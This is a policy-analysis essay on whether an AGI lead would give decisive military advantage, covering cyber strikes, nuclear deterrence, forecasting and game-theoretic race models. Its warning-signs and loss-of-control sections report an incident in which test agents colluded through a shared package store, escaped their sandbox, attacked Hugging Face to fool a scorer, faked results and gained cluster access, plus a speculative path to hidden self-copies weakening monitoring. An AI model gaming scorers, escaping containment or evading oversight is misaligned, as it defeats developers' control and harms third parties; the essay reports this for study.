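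Recent work makes the early steps more plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that people predicted: attackers could not be confident what an operation would do, complex secrecy rules hindered them, and they never had enough experts to work at scale. AI mainly relieves the shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer considers the most important reason.

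Test results support this. The security firm Irregular, cited in Just Security, found that leading models scored almost zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late that year. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made hacking far more accessible to people without special skills than the models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance gave participants no statistically significant benefit.

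But a disarming strike also depends on predicting its effects, where Sulmeyer expects AI to help less. Stealing files from 50 networks is useful even if the attacker fails to enter another ten. A strike meant to prevent retaliation has to work almost everywhere at once, on systems the attacker has never been able to rehearse against. A million programmers could build an excellent copy of the rival's network, but they could not be sure it included a backup system kept in a locked room.

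Results like those of Sperisen and colleagues also support both sides. If novices can soon do what experts used to do, the leader's rivals can too, so a strike that depends on being far ahead has to happen quickly.

The best reply to the cyber case is that faster attacks are not necessarily more effective. An article in Lawfare defines effectiveness as the ability to get into a system, produce the intended result and avoid detection. It finds little evidence that automation has improved this for capable states, which already had skilled people, and argues that attackers have less to gain from AI than many expect. In Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says people overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that can enter any network at will. He points out that Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, was very hard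 to pull off.

Defenders would have AI as well. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how it could help overstretched security teams find and repair flaws. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, because both have too many different goals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists short-lived capabilities and fleeting superiority among the features of cyber conflict. For example, a flaw that one side has saved for a war becomes useless if the other side installs an update that fixes it the week before.

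There is a good case that AI will allow larger and more damaging cyber campaigns, but the case that one strike could leave a great power unable to respond is much weaker, even before considering nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear retaliation and the limits of force

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers that RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, commissioned. Mitre was one of the editors. In one of the papers, James Fearon argues directly against the importance of wonder weapons. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let any country conquer a nuclear-armed state or force it to give up something vital.

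Fearon points out that with nuclear weapons, even the losing side in a war can destroy its enemy's cities. Before 1945, a country generally had to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. If the United States can't coerce North Korea with such a large advantage in weapons and wealth, an advantage in software would have to do something quite different to let a country coerce China or the United States.

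To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AGI would have to make possible either a strike that destroyed or disabled all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon doubts that it could do either.

A disarming strike is difficult because almost every part of it has to work. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, and disable them all at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the rest. The chance of disabling all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the country would probably still have at least one weapon.

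A supporter of the cyber case could reasonably reply to this arithmetic that failures may not be independent. If every launch order traveled over the same network, one flaw could let an attacker cut off all 100 weapons at once. Fearon takes this possibility seriously but thinks the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored contact. Nuclear states already keep much of their equipment off outside networks, and they could isolate it further or use random codes printed on paper.

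A perfect defense looks harder still. Missiles that change course unpredictably are difficult to intercept, and decoys make interception even harder. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia has already worked on a very long-range nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

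Fearon also describes a political limit on what a lead in AI software could achieve. In a war between countries without nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. Better planning software would help a country fight, but it would not make its leaders care more about a distant island than the people who live next to it do.

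Much of Fearon's argument rests on judgment, as he admits. He writes that he "would be surprised" if nobody could protect nuclear communications, and he does not know whether a one-sided cyber advantage is realistic. He also grants that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat his reasoning. But he objects that nobody can usefully discuss policy if people may give a hypothetical AGI any power that physics permits.

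### What if the countermeasures come too late?

The best reply to Fearon is that governments may not have enough time to adapt. He shows that a nuclear state has many ways to protect its ability to retaliate, but most of them take effort to put in place. Governments would have to rebuild communications, train crews and perhaps redesign submarines. Miles Brundage, another author, expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027 and argues that it could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop the ideas and habits that kept the Cold War fairly stable.

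A fast-moving leader might therefore gain an advantage over a rival's current forces, even if the rival could eventually restore its defenses. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against a country that did nothing in response. But he doubts that a leader would take the risk, because even the improved odds would be too poor when failure means losing cities. That seems right in ordinary times. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who fears being attacked first may think waiting is riskier than striking.

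The most important concession in Fearon's paper is that, in a war without nuclear weapons, one side might fight much more effectively, "at least in the short run", if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's command and communications. China could, for example, use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A software lead might then decide who controls a disputed territory, without enabling the winner to dictate terms on matters the loser considers vital.

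The two sides are probably closest here. A supporter of the force claim can point to a war that software might win, and Fearon can reply that both great powers would still exist afterward, with their nuclear weapons. Whether the advantage counts as decisive depends on whether "decisive" applies to one campaign or to the whole rivalry.

Karl Mueller, a third author in the volume, shares the Ottawa participants' worry that a government might attack because of what it believes about a rival's AI, whether or not the belief is true. Horowitz thinks such an attack very unlikely because it would make sense only if AGI were a clear finish line, second place were worthless and the attacker knew exactly what to hit and when. He doubts all three.

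### From better software to military power

Opponents of the force claim also argue that software takes a long time to change what an army can do. Fearon imagines an AGI that produces brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. People must still build factories, choose suppliers and settle thousands of small questions, often while wanting different things. The armed forces must then make thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. Mueller assumes that militaries and major economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

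Even Mitre, who introduced the wonder-weapon problem to the Senate, testified that being able to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. Mitre cited a book by Horowitz for this, and the two later helped edit the commissioned papers, so their agreement is not independent evidence. But CNAS similarly concluded that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do cost-effectively. CNAS thinks AGI could affect the balance of power in five ways, including new military capabilities and loss of control.

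In a September 2026 report summarized on CSET's *CyberAI* page, Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would lead to winning. Supporters of the force claim could answer with the six steps above, but would still have to defend the last one.

Their best reply to the point about slow production is that some software improves weapons that already exist. In Schneider's interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, says an average Ukrainian drone pilot might hit the target 15 to 20 percent of the time. With AI guidance for the last part of the flight, he says, the rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. An army would get that improvement without buying more drones if the ones it had could run the software.

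That is a huge improvement from a small change. It makes attacks cheaper, reduces the value of jamming and lets an army train replacements quickly. It also shows the limits of software, since an army with no drones would gain nothing from it. Fearon suggests that AI's greatest military contribution may be to make factories far more productive. That advantage would be enormous, but it would not come from software alone.

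### An illustration: using a six-month lead

Suppose a country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's. The useful part of the lead runs from when the country is ready to act until its rival has an equally good model to defend itself with. The preparation times below for the cyber operations and the drone update are assumptions. The figure for a chip plant comes from the range Sytsma uses.

| Use of the new AI | Preparation time | Time left before the rival catches up |
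|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation against networks that spies have already mapped | 2 months (assumed) | 4 months |
| Cyber operation that needs a long, secret infiltration | 8 months (assumed) | None; the lead ended 2 months earlier |
| Software update for drones already in service | 3 months (assumed) | 3 months |
| Major weapons program that needs a new chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years for the plant alone | None; the lead ended 2 to 6 years earlier |

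The two cyber operations differ only in how much preparation came first. According to Just Security, Chinese intelligence spent months inside US government networks in an operation, revealed in 2015, that took millions of security-clearance files. If an intrusion takes eight months and the lead lasts six, the rival has two months to look for it with AI as good as the AI that planned it. A country with good spies could therefore get more from a short lead than a country with slightly better models.

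The weapons program is less hopeless than the table suggests. If both countries took the same time to build the weapon, the leader would still have it six months before its rival. But a small difference in building speed could cancel that lead. If the leader needs 30 months, a rival that starts six months later and needs only 24 finishes at the same time. The range of build times for chip plants is four years wide, so construction speed could easily matter more than who had the idea first.

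A leader that kept improving its AI would stay six months ahead of its rival. This helps most with uses that take weeks, because the leader can always apply its latest model. It helps less with a weapon whose design was fixed two years ago, because the rival has since had a year and a half to study the problem with AI at least as good as the designers had. If AI research sped itself up and the rival fell further and further behind, the lead would matter more, but the leader would still have to wait for its chip plant to be built.

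### Why more meetings have not settled it

On the research claim, Toner and colleagues found that both camps can explain away unwelcome evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, one camp sees an explosion beginning and the other sees AI running out of easy tasks. New data may therefore not settle the argument in advance. AI companies also own much of the best data, which they release voluntarily and in pieces.

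Nobody can test the most important part of the force claim, because a country can't try out a disarming strike. The officials who know how well a nuclear command system would withstand one can't describe it in a public report. Meetings can improve the arguments on both sides, but they can't establish whether such a strike would work. An expert who changed their mind after a classified briefing could not tell the other participants why.

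The experts also mean different things by an advantage. Mitre's example is a strike that prevents a cyber response, while Fearon mainly asks whether one country could invade or coerce a nuclear power, so both could be right. The editors of the commissioned papers did not ask contributors to use a common definition of AGI, and Fearon deliberately uses the term for everything from current models to superintelligence. This makes his argument broader but makes it harder to identify the kind of AI that would change his mind.

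Different experts also tend to study the research claim and the force claim. The CSET workshop concentrated on whether AI can automate AI research, while most of the commissioned papers are about how states would behave if AGI arrived. Whether a software lead would be decisive depends on both claims, but experts on one mostly have to take the other on trust.

Organizers could make progress by asking participants for a probability at each step instead of a single opinion about decisive advantage. Suppose one participant gives an 80 percent chance that automated research will greatly widen a lead, a 50 percent chance that the leader could then cripple a great power's conventional forces, and a 2 percent chance that it could also prevent nuclear retaliation. Multiplying these gives a 0.8 percent chance of a decisive advantage. Another participant gives 20, 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to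 4 percent. In an open discussion, the first would sound like the believer in AI and the second like the skeptic, and they might spend the day arguing about AI research. But the second thinks a decisive advantage is five times as likely as the first does, because they disagree about whether the leader could prevent nuclear retaliation.

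## Other lasting splits: timing, warning signs, loss of control and whether to race

Experts could also put probabilities on parts of four other lasting disputes: when AGI will arrive, whether warning signs will come first, whether people will keep control of it, and whether the United States should race to build it. These estimates would help least with the question of racing, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which risks are worth taking.

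### When will AGI arrive?

The published accounts contain many early dates, but organizers chose half of those in the table.

| Case | Assumption or view about timing | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore workshop, 2024 | Rapid AI progress might continue into the 2030s before slowing | Panelists |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Superintelligence exists by 2030 in three of five scenarios | Organizers |
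| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Uncontrolled AI agents attack within 12 to 18 months | Organizers |
| Two Moonshots, 2025 | China aims for AGI within 12 months, and a US company then claims to have it | Organizers |
| Capitol forum, 2025 | Estimates run from within the decade to 10 or 20 years away | Participants |
| Practitioner survey, 2026 | The median forecast for AGI is 2032 | Respondents |

Only the dates given by panelists, participants and respondents are evidence of what people believed. These dates weakly suggest that security specialists came to expect AGI sooner, but different people attended each event, and the Livermore panelists were discussing AI progress in general.

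Better evidence of a shift comes from outside the meetings. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to write most of the first draft. They found that surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and projections based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. In the latest large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116.

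The security practitioners' median forecast for AGI was 15 years earlier than the researchers' 2047. But the researchers answered in 2023 and the practitioners in 2026, after other forecasts had also moved earlier, so the gap does not show that officials expect AGI sooner than scientists do. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing a question's wording can shift answers by ten to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

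A good way to judge forecasters is to compare their old predictions with what happened. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacked the settled forecasts needed for this. Standard tests of AI ability are a poor substitute, because models often reach the top score within two years of a test's release. Sarma and colleagues also found that the most influential forecasting methods lacked independent checks. They want outsiders to attack the methods' assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as rigorously as experts do in climate modeling.

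Some very early dates for AGI come from people with a stake in the outcome, so forecasters' independence matters. Sarma and colleagues count leaders of frontier AI companies among the credible forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

If a scored record of forecasts showed that most people had underestimated AI progress, it would weaken the argument that early dates for AGI are mostly hype. But it would be weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a model that can solve difficult test problems may be unable to run a months-long project, and people who underestimated progress over a year or two could overestimate it over the next six years.

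Experts came no closer to agreeing on whether AGI is a useful term. Some participants at the Capitol forum and some survey respondents rejected the term. In December 2025, The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* argued that nobody knew how to define AGI or whether it was possible, but that governments should still guard against the worst outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the forum produced a way around the problem, which was to tie the risks to growing abilities, such as reasoning and working independently, instead of to a single milestone.

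Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider the assumption that AGI is distant if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Officials could agree on what to do in either case without agreeing on whether to call the system AGI. They would still have to agree on how to measure both developments, and AI companies have most of the data on AI research.

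### Warning signs and the July 2026 incident

Survey respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The intrusion happened while the survey was still open, but respondents could not have known about it.

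OpenAI had been testing how well several models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

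Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

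OpenAI's first account described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had done so honestly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

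The first signs had appeared weeks earlier, in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents posting messages and getting internet access that they should not have had. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the software store. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by July 8 agents had set up a new board.

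OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had improved the system after learning what to look for.

The incident supports the complaint from some survey respondents that nobody had a process for acting on a warning sign. It is weaker evidence that there will always be a sign, since these agents made little effort to hide from people. They did research ways to alter their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked results. But the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated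 to deceive humans.

Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, draws a more worrying conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer, so the next group might not leave such a clear warning. That is a reasonable inference from what the agents could do, but the investigation did not test how well they would hide from people.

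### Did OpenAI lose control?

Players in Robot Insurgency had to assume that AI agents could attack real systems without anyone directing them. The Hugging Face incident showed that this can happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite other incidents, disclosed in July and August 2026, in which models from developers other than OpenAI also got past their limits.

The incident does not settle whether people could permanently lose control. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, after the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The agents were acting outside human direction, but people could stop them once it was clear what was happening. The agents in RAND's scenario were much harder to stop because they had spread to computers around the world.

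People who think the danger is manageable can point to the missing safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But that reduction may not be enough for a company that runs huge numbers of agents. If safeguards cut the rate of misbehavior from one agent in 100 to one in 10,000, 100 out of a million agents would still misbehave.

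Cotra places the incident more than halfway between the cheating seen six months earlier and a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. These copies could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its AI development. Governments and armed forces that depended on the company's systems would also be vulnerable.

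The prediction about hidden copies is fairly specific, and companies could look for evidence of it. The later steps are much less certain, because they require people to keep handing over work without noticing or responding. In this incident, OpenAI did respond by adding monitoring and isolation, and it treated the incident as a "warning shot" about possible loss of control.

METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behavior. Answering these questions would narrow the dispute more than further details of the break-in would.

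It is hard to tell whether experts' views on loss of control have converged since 2023. The two early workshops mostly discussed autonomy in weapons, while the 2026 respondents' estimates clustered toward both ends of the scale. The institute could ask the same 111 people again now that they know about the incident. If the low estimates rose and the high ones did not change, the evidence would have narrowed the gap.

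### The best arguments for racing and for restraint

In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues saw a split between outpacing China and seeking an understanding with it. The same split came up in the survey, where some respondents emphasized winning and others would have moved resources into arms control even if that meant less capable AI.

The best argument for racing is that the United States cannot make China slow down by slowing down itself. If China hurries anyway, American restraint may leave the world in much the same danger and make China more likely to get the benefits of being first, which could include military advantages, new markets and influence over technical standards. A leader can also use part of its lead to work on safety, which is harder for a country struggling to catch up. Delay also makes ordinary people wait longer for AI's benefits, and more than half of those who described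 AI's promise in the survey mentioned health.

The best argument for restraint is that winning the race would not protect a country from some of the worst outcomes. An uncontrolled AGI, or a pandemic created with an AGI's help, would harm the winner's citizens too, and the damage may be permanent, unlike the loss of a year's progress. Racing leaves less time to prevent such a catastrophe and gives rivals a reason to hurry too.

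### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put both arguments into a simple mathematical model. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of reaching AGI first.
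- *B* is the value of coming second.
- *c* is the cost to each country of the extra risk if either one accelerates.
- *x* is the chance, below one half, that a country at the normal pace beats a rival that accelerates.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
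|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If a country accelerates while its rival is careful, its expected prize rises by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it loses *c*. Suppose first place is worth 100 (*A*), second place is worth 40 (*B*), and a careful country has a 30 percent chance (*x*) of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises the country's expected prize by 0.2 × 60, or 12.

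If the extra risk lowers payoffs by only 5, each country gets 70 when both are careful, but a country that races alone gets 77. Each therefore has a reason to race, and when both do, each gets 65. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both were careful.

If the extra risk lowers a country's payoff by 20, racing alone brings only 62, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to race gets 50 by racing too and only 38 by holding back. Two governments that both understand the danger could therefore still race because each distrusts the other.

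### What would make cooperation hold?

In the model, one of several ways to make cooperation more stable is to raise the value of coming second. If an agreement to share the benefits increased that value from 40 to 80, the gain from racing alone would fall from 12 to 4. That is less than the loss of 5 in the more competitive example, so mutual restraint would become stable even if AGI were no more dangerous than before.

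Another is to convince both governments that the risk is large. Each also needs to know that the other is convinced, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways of sharing information and verifying promises.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. If either accelerates, both race from then on. The threat of a race can sustain restraint if AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries gain more in each round from mutual caution than from mutual racing. It works poorly if AGI may arrive next year, because little time is left to punish cheating. The dispute over timing therefore affects the dispute over racing, since governments that expect AGI soon may find an agreement harder to sustain. The threat also fails if neither side can detect cheating.

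The case for matching a racing rival depends on the model's assumption that one country's acceleration creates all of the extra risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add more. In the example, if it added more than 12 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. This is probably the best reply to the claim that restraint is pointless if China won't join in, though its strength depends on how much danger each extra racer adds.

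Other assumptions also favor a neat answer: both countries face the same payoffs and perceive the same risks, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. Real governments disagree about all of this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the same rivalry and finds that the two sides end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated rounds make competition worse in Root's model but can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. The models help show which assumptions matter, but they can't predict what Washington and Beijing will do.

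Frelinger and Mueller propose making the United States better able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. In the terms of the RAND model, this would raise the value of second place and so reduce the pressure to race. But protection against accidents could increase that pressure, because a country that feels safer from them has less reason to be careful.

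The dispute over racing showed little sign of narrowing between 2023 and 2026. Most survey respondents supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but they rated international coordination as the least effective of the listed ways to prevent a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. No team in the Intelligence Rising game had delayed a system over safety, so real danger can evidently produce restraint that the game did not. But a company can pause after its own security failure without a rival government's agreement.

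### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

Each dispute combines questions of fact with a choice about acceptable risk.

| Dispute | Evidence that could narrow it | Choice that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Scored forecasts and tests of long, independent projects | How much to spend preparing for an early date that may be unlikely |
| Warning signs | Trials of whether monitoring catches hidden misbehavior | How many false alarms and delays to accept |
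| Loss of control | Tests of whether safeguards still work on more capable agents | What chance of failure to tolerate |
| Racing | Trials of verification, and estimates of the danger each racer adds | How to weigh national advantage against a danger to everyone |

Survey respondents disagreed widely about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for AI leadership. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, while 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher. Such differences can divide officials who accept the same forecast. Two officials might agree that a crash program has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and would cut China's chance of reaching AGI first from 50 percent to 20 percent, yet one may support the program and the other oppose it. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement.

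Evidence can still change how much such a disagreement matters. If tests showed that the program's risk was one in a million, both officials might support it, and if the risk were 50 percent, both might oppose it. In either case, they would reach the same decision even though their values still differed.

*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) examines two duties that can conflict when leaders are deciding whether to race: their special obligations to their own citizens and their duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry catastrophic and irreversible risk, and only then pursue national advantage among those that remain. This gives the restraint camp a principle that still leaves room for national interests. A supporter of racing could accept the principle and reply that letting China win also carries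 a catastrophic risk. The two sides would then have to compare those risks, which is partly a question of fact, and decide how small a risk must be before a leader may take it.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that both camps could share. They argue that people need a way to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and that building it requires enough stability between rival powers. Someone who wants to race and someone who wants an agreement with China could both accept these goals, but they would still disagree about whether an American lead makes that stability more or less likely.
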